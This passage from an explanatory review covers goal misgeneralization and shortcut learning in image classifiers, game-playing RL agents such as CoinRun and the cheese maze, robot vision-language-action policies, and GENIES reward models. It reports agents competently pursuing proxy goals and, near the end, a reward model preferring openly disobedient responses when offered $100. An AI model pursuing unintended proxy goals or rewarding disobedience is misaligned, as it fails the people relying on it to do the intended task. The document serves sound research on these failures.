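Other experiments indicate where the error arises. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models did not need the name to recall the usual number. Keeping the counted parts sharp and blurring everything else raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In the earlier study, blanking out the background raised it by 21 points. Recognizing the subject therefore seems to trigger the familiar answer. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models attended less to the relevant parts when they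 gave the usual number, and that strengthening this attention made them more accurate, so at least some of the information needed for a correct count was already inside the model. This is the pattern expected of a shortcut, where the model can process the core feature to some extent but another cue determines the answer.

### Which shifts broad data has handled

The distinction between new combinations and new values doesn't separate the successes from the failures as neatly as the two studies of CLIP suggest.

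| Source | What was new to the model | Kind of shift | Accuracy without and with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023 | Sketches unlike any close match in training, though other sketches remained | Mostly new combinations | 50.2% → 44.8% |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2024 | Drawings, paintings and graphics | New value | 39.6% → 17.8% |
| Li and colleagues, CLIP ViT-H/14 | Six artificial distortions | New value | 99.8% → 57.3% |
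| Vo and colleagues | Familiar subjects with one detail changed | Mostly new combinations | 100% → 17.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Familiar subjects with an unusual number of parts | Mostly new combinations | 91.6% → 49.5% |

The size of each drop depends on the difficulty of the test, so the rows can't be used to rank the shifts. Even so, models that had no trouble with ordinary chickens failed on three-legged ones, a new combination of things the models had already seen separately.

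The difference may depend on whether the training data show the two features varying separately. A web dataset includes both photographs and drawings of dogs, cars and teapots. A model can learn from these that an object's style doesn't determine what it is, and apply this to an object it has never seen drawn. The same dataset shows each species with one number of legs, because leg count hardly varies within a species in nature. The model therefore has no evidence from the dataset that species and leg count can vary separately. If this explanation is right, broad data helps with a new combination when many similar combinations already occur in the data. When the data almost always pair two features, a combination that breaks the pairing may be as difficult as a new value. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, which would require training models on datasets in which leg counts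 vary for some species but not for others.

The models still had some success with new values. CLIP learned something about drawings from photographs, and the largest models recognized many images under distortions that they had rarely or never seen. This suggests that training on varied images gives some general skill, and that this skill has grown, but that it falls well short of what the same models achieve when the condition is in their training data.

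Developers therefore cannot count on broad data to remove shortcuts without knowing what the data contain. Broad data has reliably helped where the training set includes enough examples in which the shortcut fails, and drawings are the best-documented case. For other conditions, the results range from a loss of a few points to nearly complete failure, and accuracy on ordinary images does little to predict which will occur. For example, Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the sixteen models on normal pictures but below their average on altered ones.

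## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

Researchers can use video games to test whether counterexamples in training correct a wrong goal the way they correct a visual shortcut. In a game, researchers control exactly where the reward is and can see whether an agent pursuing the wrong goal still plays well.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The player starts at the far left and dies if it touches an obstacle on the way to the coin.

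Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 such levels. The coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, and a level ended as soon as the agent reached the coin. For the test, they moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. They counted two kinds of failure:

- If the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end, it had failed in capability. The team measured this on levels like those in training.
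- If the agent missed the coin but reached the end, its goal had misgeneralized. The team measured this on levels with the coin moved.

Reaching the end of a level requires the same jumps and dodges as fetching a coin from there, so an agent that reaches the end has kept its skills. Ten training runs with different random seeds produced the same behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a more formal test, which estimates the probability that an agent's path came from pursuing some reward rather than reacting mechanically to whatever was in front of it. They tried it on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The probability was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments, so the CoinRun result depends on the simpler count.

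An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the right will still often collect it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The failures included levels where it died or got stuck. A program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from surviving the obstacles more often. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

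Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, to account for accidental hits. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have attracted it a little. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

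Armstrong and colleagues also tested their company's proprietary training method. It compared images from training with unlabelled images from 50 test levels and proposed two possible goals, reaching the end of the level and reaching the coin. A person chose the coin, and after further training on that goal, the agent collected it in 71.7% of levels. The images therefore contained enough information to tell the goals apart, and one choice by a person was enough to select between them. But even this agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the miss rate reflects skill as well as goals.

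Different parts of one agent can also learn different proxies from the same rewards. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chose its movements, and a critic, which predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin did not detectably change them. The team then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic predicted the most reward just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

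### How much variety corrects the goal

The CoinRun failure is fairly easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in only 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agent became much more likely to pursue it, and raising that percentage helped further.

The large classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, kept their shortcut even when one simulated example in ten contradicted it. The core feature in their training data was noisy, whereas the coin in CoinRun perfectly predicts reward, so only an agent that runs right has exceptions to memorize, up to 2,000 of them. This may explain why the results differ, though the CoinRun study did not test it.

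Training levels don't have to cover every possible coin position. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20% of each level, and it then sought coins anywhere in the level. This supports the optimistic view that moderate variety in training can generalize to values the agent never saw.

Results were less encouraging in a second game, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be partly because, when the region is small, a mouse heading for the corner still ends up near the cheese. That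 can't be the whole explanation, because the coins that corrected the agent of Shah and colleagues were also close to the old location.

Extra feedback has the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) also varied the size of the region where the goal could appear, and added a reward model informed by a language model to discourage the proxy. The reward model improved test reward at seven region sizes but did not help at size 1, where the intended goal and the proxy were indistinguishable in training.

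In CoinRun and the fixed-cheese maze, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training, but it did not in a third game that Langosco and colleagues built, keys and chests. The agent needed one key to open each chest and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Keys may have been easier to learn as a goal because the agent found them more often than it opened chests.

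Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing but protected it from monsters. After training on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent kept collecting shields in longer games even after it had destroyed all the monsters. Its reward had been correct throughout training. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

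In another of their games, the agent's own improvement caused the distribution shift. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it chopped so poorly that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and none grew back. Growing competence exposed the wrong goal, but that competence came from longer training, not a larger network.

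### Colour, shape and the random seed

Most of these proxies were locations or useful objects. Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual cues, color and shape, against each other. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

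This seems to show that the agent had learned to pursue a colour rather than a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific explanation. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours, where training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

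In the new maze, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. The researchers could therefore check skill and preference separately. Agents heading for one object also stepped on another, invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the choice was between the gem and a green line, the object an agent pursued depended on its seed, with many preferring the line and others the gem. Most were as skilful as before.

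Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced this to how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that uses the red channel can't see a pure green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel can see both objects, and may prefer the one with the familiar shape. An apparent preference for shape can therefore result from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

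To test this, they trained 100 more agents on a plain black background. Given a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The more an agent preferred green to red, the more it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the channel explanation predicts. But this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape too.

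Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Some agents behaved unlike any of the others. For example, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers describe such outliers as roughly 1-in-500 cases. That figure is imprecise because a single case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90, and because they searched many measurements for unusual agents. Still, the result shows that a developer who trains one model, or even ten, may not see the full range of goals that the same training can produce.

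The study closely links visual cues to learned goals, because the cue an agent used to find its target determined what it pursued after the shift, usually competently. But the training reward never specified whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers meant "line". According to the study, the maze may also be too simple for agents to learn a meaningful concept of shape, and more complex agents would probably show real preferences between colour and shape.

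### Average reward and worst-case regret

The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues described earlier concerns training that maximizes average reward. The same paper examines an alternative.

Let V(π, θ) be the average reward, from 0 to 1, that a policy π earns in level θ. Ordinary training pursues the maximum expected value (MEV) objective. It looks for the policy with the highest average of V(π, θ) over a fixed mix of training levels, much as ERM looks for the lowest average loss. The alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level:

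G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The minimax expected regret (MMER) objective looks for the policy whose average regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the mix of levels to make that regret as high as possible. In effect, it judges each policy by the level where it falls furthest short.

As an invented example, suppose a game has two levels. The first, with the coin at the right-hand end, is used in 999 of every 1,000 training rounds. The second, with the coin in the middle, is used in the remaining round. Perfect play earns a reward of 1 in either level.

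| Policy | Reward, coin at the end | Reward, coin in the middle | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs right, perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Seeks the coin, a little clumsily | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Seeks the coin, perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Running right earns a higher average reward than the clumsy coin-seeker and only 0.001 less than perfect play, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average would accept it. But running right has the largest maximum regret of the three, and the same tolerance applied to maximum regret would rule it out. If the middle position came up only once in a million rounds, running right would have an even higher average reward, but its maximum regret would still be 1.

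Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this protection is general. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy plays perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level, and so at most ε on any mix of levels it meets in use. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't observe everything, because two levels that look alike may not share a best policy. It also covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

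An adversary that minimizes the agent's reward could choose an unsolvable level, where every policy earns zero and the agent learns nothing about its goal. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose such a level, because regret there is also zero.

### Results in grid worlds

In practice, developers can only approximate the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well such approximations work in three grid worlds based on the earlier games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually shares a square with a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

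Ordinary training drew new levels at random from a fixed mix. Agents pursued the intended goal only when the share of levels distinguishing it from the proxy reached about 10% in the corner and keys-and-chests games, and about 1% in the dish game. With smaller shares, they did well on the usual levels but competently pursued the proxy on the distinguishing ones. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun would therefore not be enough in every game. Memorizing individual exceptions is unlikely to have caused these failures, because training kept generating new levels. More likely, the rare levels had too little effect on the average, as the theorem allows.

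The regret-based methods keep a store of levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short, and train on those more often. One method replays levels it has already drawn, and another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. In the corner game, the agent learned the intended goal under all the regret-based methods when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and under some methods with fewer. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret calculations, worked well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

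The first of two main exceptions was that replay can't emphasize a distinguishing level that never appears, and it seldom finds one that is very rare. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the team allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

The other exception came in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when regret was estimated rather than calculated exactly. The exact calculation used a program that solved each level, which developers won't have for most real tasks. The estimate took the best result the agent had ever achieved in a level and subtracted its current average. Agents seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so this method could underestimate the best possible result and make the regret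 look small. The adversary was then unlikely to choose the levels that would have corrected the goal.

These results weaken the first step of the pessimistic argument, because a training method can amplify rare evidence that would get little weight in an average. But this kind of training also needs a good estimate of how much better the agent could have done, which the optimist must supply in addition to situations where the proxy fails and correct rewards in those situations.

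### What happens with larger networks

None of these experiments compared small networks with large ones; they varied the training levels, the random seed and the training objective. Langosco and colleagues used one convolutional architecture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, like Ramanauskas and Şimşek, used the same design or a close variant. The experiments provide good evidence that training can select a proxy goal, but hardly any evidence about whether a larger agent is more or less likely to acquire one.

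There are theoretical arguments on both sides. Ngo and colleagues warn that greater capability can serve a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reply in part that more capable systems should also be better adversaries, and so better at finding the rare situations that reveal such a goal. That would help only if developers used such adversaries in training.

Researchers could test this directly by training networks of several sizes on the same CoinRun levels and finding, for each size, the smallest share of levels with a moved coin that corrects the goal. If the memorization account applies to agents, larger networks might need a larger share when the set of levels is fixed, but not when training keeps generating new ones. If larger networks learn more from rare evidence, they would need a smaller share in both cases. Researchers would have to train many agents at each size, because in the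 colour experiments the random seed alone could change what an agent pursued.

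## Robot policies that let the camera view choose the task

Unlike the game agents, which each had one task to learn, a general-purpose robot learns many tasks, and a person tells it which one to do. Most of these robots now run on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy learns mainly by imitating movements recorded while people steered a robot through a task. If something in the scene predicts the task as well as the instruction does, the policy can use it as a shortcut and later carry out a task that nobody requested.

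### A spoon, a towel and a Coke can

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), an open collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. In a simulated scene that resembled recordings from one part of OXE, called RT-1, they instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from another part, called Bridge. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in RT-1. The researchers attribute such mistakes to policies choosing a task by viewpoint, background or texture.

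To test this explanation, they created a shortcut on purpose. They took π0, a VLA policy already pretrained on a large amount of robot data, and fine-tuned it on a real robot arm with two bags always in view on the table. In 20 demonstrations, filmed by the left camera, the instruction was to put the tissue bag on the plate. In another 20, filmed by the right camera, the instruction was to put the snack bag on the plate. When the policy was then given the snack-bag instruction with the left camera's view, it tended to go for the tissue bag. Fine-tuning had included both that view and that instruction, but never together, and the extensive pretraining did not prevent this error.

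### Why fragmented data creates the shortcut

OXE is large, but the version that Xing and colleagues analysed is divided into 27 sub-datasets, most with fewer than ten tasks. Of its 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. The images within each sub-dataset also vary much less than those in web image collections. The view alone therefore often reveals which sub-dataset an episode comes from, and so which tasks are likely.

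The researchers describe this with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a factor is its uncertainty in bits. An even choice between two values has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among eight has an entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information I(u,v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Here u is a factor that matters for the task, such as the object to pick up, and v is one that doesn't, such as the viewpoint.

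Suppose a dataset has two sub-datasets of equal size that share no objects and no viewpoints, and that u and v are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, and nothing more. That is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so I(u,v) = 1 bit. The entropy of u across the whole dataset is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus that same bit:

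H(u) = ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)] + 1,

and likewise for v. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). The normalized mutual information is then

2·I(u,v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4).

The table applies the formula to sub-datasets in which every object and viewpoint is equally common.

| Objects and viewpoints in each sub-dataset | C | Mutual information | Normalized | Objects still possible once the viewpoint is known |
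|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 of each | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 8 of each | 12 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 | 8 of 16 |

As variety within the sub-datasets increases, the normalized mutual information falls, because the viewpoint accounts for a smaller part of what the policy must work out. This weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, since the viewpoint still rules out exactly half of the objects. Removing the shortcut requires overlap between the sub-datasets. If both used the same viewpoints equally often, the mutual information would be zero.

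Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for partial overlap, which falls towards zero as the sub-datasets share more values. Their proof holds only if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose both contain the same two objects and two viewpoints, but one object and one viewpoint each appear in 99% of the first sub-dataset, and the other object and viewpoint each appear in 99% of the second. The bound is then zero, but the true normalized value is about 0.86. So adding a few recordings from the other camera would not remove the link between object and viewpoint.

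The calculation shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a policy will prefer it to the instruction. To explain why it might, the researchers point to the distance between sub-datasets, which in OXE is greater for images than for the wording of instructions. In a simple linear model, the factor with the larger gap between sub-datasets receives larger updates at the start of training. This resembles Hermann and colleagues' finding that classifiers favoured the cue with the stronger signal.

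### Breaking the link between view and task

Xing and colleagues first tested the theory in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, using two sub-datasets that paired different ranges of viewpoints with different object positions. They trained three policies: π0, a smaller VLA policy called MiniVLA, and a vision-only policy that received no instructions. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcut use in all three. The policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to complete the task. More varied object positions helped the two VLA policies but not the vision-only one, perhaps because it had no instruction indicating which object mattered.

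MiniVLA had some success on new pairings when its ten tasks shared two viewpoints, but none when the researchers used ten viewpoints and tied each to one task. By the formula for mutual information, this change increased what the viewpoint revealed about the task from 1 bit to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Judged only by its number of viewpoints, the second dataset would have seemed five times as diverse.

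The team tried two remedies on the real robot. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The second used an image generator to show each scene from the other camera's position.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Each object filmed from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both | 0 | 0.75 |
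| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object had a larger effect than the theory requires. If that object made up half of each camera's recordings, the mutual information between task and viewpoint would fall only from 1 bit to 0.5. Each original object was still recorded from only one viewpoint, yet the policy stopped using viewpoint to choose between them. It apparently learned from the third object that viewpoint and task can vary separately, and applied this to the others. CLIP's success on unfamiliar sketches may have a similar cause.

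People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 if the robot clearly performed the shortcut task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. The experiments were small, with ten trials for each of two swapped pairings, so the success rates would correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The gain from the third object is probably not due to chance, but the difference between the two remedies could be. The simulated tests used different settings for each policy, so they can't show whether larger policies rely on the shortcut less. The team also didn't identify which cues the policies trained on all of OXE were using.

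### When the instruction is nearly redundant

A policy lowers its training loss little by using instructions that it could guess from the scene. *APT* (2026) quantifies this. If at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction remains once the policy has seen the scene, the best policy that ignores instructions has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses them. If every scene comes with only one instruction, ε is zero and using the instruction cannot improve the loss. Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this result does not establish how often training will produce a policy that ignores instructions.

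In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with them. The test scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so a policy could score almost as well without instructions by doing whatever the scene suggested. To expose policies that rely on the scene in this way, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced a benchmark that keeps the familiar LIBERO scenes but changes the task in each to another feasible one.

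Some policies do respond to the instruction, but incorrectly. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested policies on layouts that recombined position (top or bottom) with colour (red or blue). GR00T-N1.6 chose the correct object every time when the instruction gave its position, but only 5% of the time when it gave its colour, even though guessing would have been right half the time. The policy had apparently learned to move down whenever the instruction contained the word "red", wherever the red object was. It used a word as its shortcut and failed to use the picture.

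### A wrong goal or a misunderstood instruction

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether these failures count as goal misgeneralization. It studies two newer policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, after fine-tuning on LIBERO. It separates changes that leave the demonstrated movement correct, such as rewording the instruction, from changes that require a different movement, such as swapping two objects' positions. When a different movement was required, success rates were at least 42 percentage points lower than on ordinary tasks.

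The team then examined what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of them it followed a familiar behaviour: usually the original task, sometimes another task from training or a mixture. It at least approximately followed the changed request in 27%, and its movements lost all coherence in only 4%. In one case, when told to put a plate on the cabinet, it neatly put a bowl there, as it had in training. GR00T-N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of its trials. People assigned these labels too, but a second person labelled 117 of the trials and mostly agreed on which behaviour was familiar.

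When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, π0.5 adjusted and reached it, so the policy was not simply replaying recorded movements. In nine trials they both swapped the objects and shifted them. Each time, the policy still adjusted to the shift, but it tracked the object that now stood in the old target's place instead of the one named in the instruction.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal representation that guides π0.5's movements with one computed for a different task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 trials without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. The replacement also removed the policy's live view of the scene, so the experiment shows that this representation influences where the arm goes, but not that the policy holds a separate goal it could complete.

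A policy that skilfully completes the wrong task fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, with an unintended goal such as "do the task that usually goes with this view". But the policy may be unable to connect the words with the objects, like a cook who makes the usual dish because they can't read the order. In that case it lacks a skill and has no competing goal. Xing and colleagues corrected their policy with a little tuning, which Shah and colleagues would count as a sign that it was already capable, but the added demonstrations may have taught the missing skill.

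A policy that never learned to use instructions has a capability failure in language, even if it can handle objects well. π0.5 is closer to goal misgeneralization, because changing the instruction often switched it to another familiar task, which it then carried out. But it pursued the wrong goal only through a short, well-practised movement, whereas the CoinRun agent ran through whole levels it had never seen. Following instructions is also a matter of degree. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that current VLA policies do not reliably obey instructions about how to perform a task, even when designers built them to follow instructions about which task to do.

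### More demonstrations and different demonstrations

More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original LIBERO demonstrations they used from 25% to 100%, but success on exchanged positions and changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below ordinary success. They then added demonstrations in which a changed scene required a different movement for the same instruction, mostly by mirroring the scene and the robot's path. Combined with a training method that processed each original together with its altered version, these demonstrations raised average success from 36% to 59% on exchanged positions, but only from 21% to 28% on changed tasks.

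In a test on a real robot, each policy trained on 400 demonstrations. With the object in a new position, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the policy trained on four layouts succeeded in 30. Adding the paired training method raised this to 35, so most of the improvement came from varying the layouts.

Training on the altered scenes helped only with the distinctions they contained. In trials with a new destination, π0.5 had wrongly completed the original placement 29 times out of 30, and after the training it did so 3 times out of 30. But when the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl, because every instruction in that set of tasks had mentioned the bowl. In another attempt, mirroring some scenes from front to back changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on ordinary tasks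 fell from 94% to 24%. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the image did not make clear which movement was right.

An earlier observation seems more favourable to scaling up data. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built STEVE-1, an agent for the video game Minecraft that follows short text instructions or video clips. Its most common mistakes included generalizing too far. For example, after a clip of someone punching a cow, it might punch whichever animal was nearest. The researchers compared this to goal misgeneralization and remarked that the tendency "decreases with scale". In their example, the agent was asked to look up and punch a tree to get wood. A version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while one trained on more data first walked to a tree.

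This remark is a qualitative impression, and Lifshitz and colleagues called for closer measurement. By scale they meant the amount of training data, not model size. The example could also show growing capability, since an agent that punches the air has copied part of the requested behaviour without achieving anything. They measured success rather than misgeneralization, and the results were mixed. The agent collected much more wood and dirt once it had trained on about 60 million frames, but its seed collection did not improve significantly after 20 million. The dataset had 54 million frames, so some of the later gains came from training on the same recordings again.

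The agent also often ignored its instruction and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected for this at run time, without retraining the agent. They computed its scores for each possible action with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference. With this correction, it collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt. The correction would have no effect if the scores did not depend on the instruction, so the gain shows that the agent had learned more about its instructions than its ordinary behaviour revealed. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes a similar correction for robots.

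### Larger models

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the widest range of model sizes. A VLA policy usually has a backbone, a pretrained model that processes images and text, and a smaller part that produces movements. The team froze backbones of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and trained the same kind of movement network on each. They tested the policies on ordinary LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-PRO, which alters those tasks.

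| Backbone | Parameters | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% |

Within the two smaller families, success on ordinary tasks rose with size, but success on altered tasks did not rise steadily. The largest model did much better on altered tasks, but size may not be the reason, because that model belongs to a different family with different pretraining and received more than twice as many input tokens for each observation. Yu and colleagues also changed only the objects and the surroundings, and did not swap positions or ask for new tasks. Chen and colleagues class LIBERO-PRO's object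 changes among those that can leave the demonstrated movement correct. The 45.1% therefore doesn't show that a larger backbone is better at choosing the right task.

Larger backbones needed fewer demonstrations. With five demonstrations per task on one set of ordinary LIBERO tasks, the policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 77.4% of attempts, and the policy with a 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 39.4%. With 50 per task, the rates were 95.4% and 85.6%. On a real robot that had to plug in a charger from unfamiliar starting positions, the same two backbones led to 8 and 5 successes in 15 trials each, a difference too small to be good evidence that the larger backbone helped.

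Other comparisons from 2026 found smaller or less consistent gains. In *StarVLA-α*, going from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters clearly improved results on the harder benchmarks, but going to 8 billion added little. *GigaBrain-0.7* found that larger backbones were not uniformly better on real robots. *LAP* compared models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A replica of π0.5 stopped improving early and got worse at larger sizes, while a policy that learned to describe its actions in language kept improving. *LAP* measured prediction error on held-out recordings from the same data mixture, where a shortcut would still work.

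Only *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) measured the viewpoint shortcut itself across many newer policies. It used two LIBERO tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl's location when it first closed, so no human scoring was needed. The shortcut appeared again, but its frequency varied between policies on the same data, so the dataset alone does not determine how often it occurs. Pretraining on robot actions helped SmolVLA, a compact policy, succeed at least sometimes at every viewpoint gap. Replacing its backbone generally made it worse. A backbone's performance on general vision and language tasks did not predict how often the resulting policy took the shortcut.

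## Scale and misgeneralization in language models

Many language models come in several sizes, so researchers can give a small and a large version the same further training and compare how they generalize. Few of the game and robot studies made this comparison. However, some of the best-known language model experiments do not concern goal misgeneralization, because their training examples showed bad behaviour and a model that later behaved badly had learned from a faulty signal. Experiments with a correct signal are fewer and use smaller models.

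### Reward models on unfamiliar instructions

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. Developers can use these judgements to train an assistant, so if the reward model has learned the wrong rule, the assistant may learn it too.

Each test used two datasets. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model on the source dataset and measured its accuracy on the target dataset, where guessing would be right half the time. They built 69 such pairs, of two kinds:

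- In an extreme shift, source and target look very different, but the researchers did not design the pair to expose a particular mistake. Examples are going from programming problems to questions about US history, from English to Spanish, or from easy puzzles to hard ones.
- In a probing shift, the target separates following the instruction from something that went along with it in the source. In one source dataset the better response was always the shorter one, and in its target it was always the longer one. Another target offers $100 for disobeying the instruction.

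The source labels were mostly right. A student who reviewed samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. But the labels were also consistent with rules other than "prefer the response that follows the instruction". The tests therefore resemble those for goal misgeneralization, although a reward model judges responses and does not act.

Clymer and colleagues also checked whether the models were capable of the target task by tuning copies on up to 650 examples from the target, or from a version of it without the misleading cue. In most cases, these copies were nearly always right. Because so little tuning was enough, most failures on the targets were not capability failures by Shah and colleagues' standard.

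The probing shifts showed that the largest model, LLaMA-30B, had not learned to recognize when a response follows an instruction, although its results on the extreme shifts suggested it had. It reached 84% accuracy on US history after training on programming problems. But after training on ordinary instructions, it favoured openly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobedience, and accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

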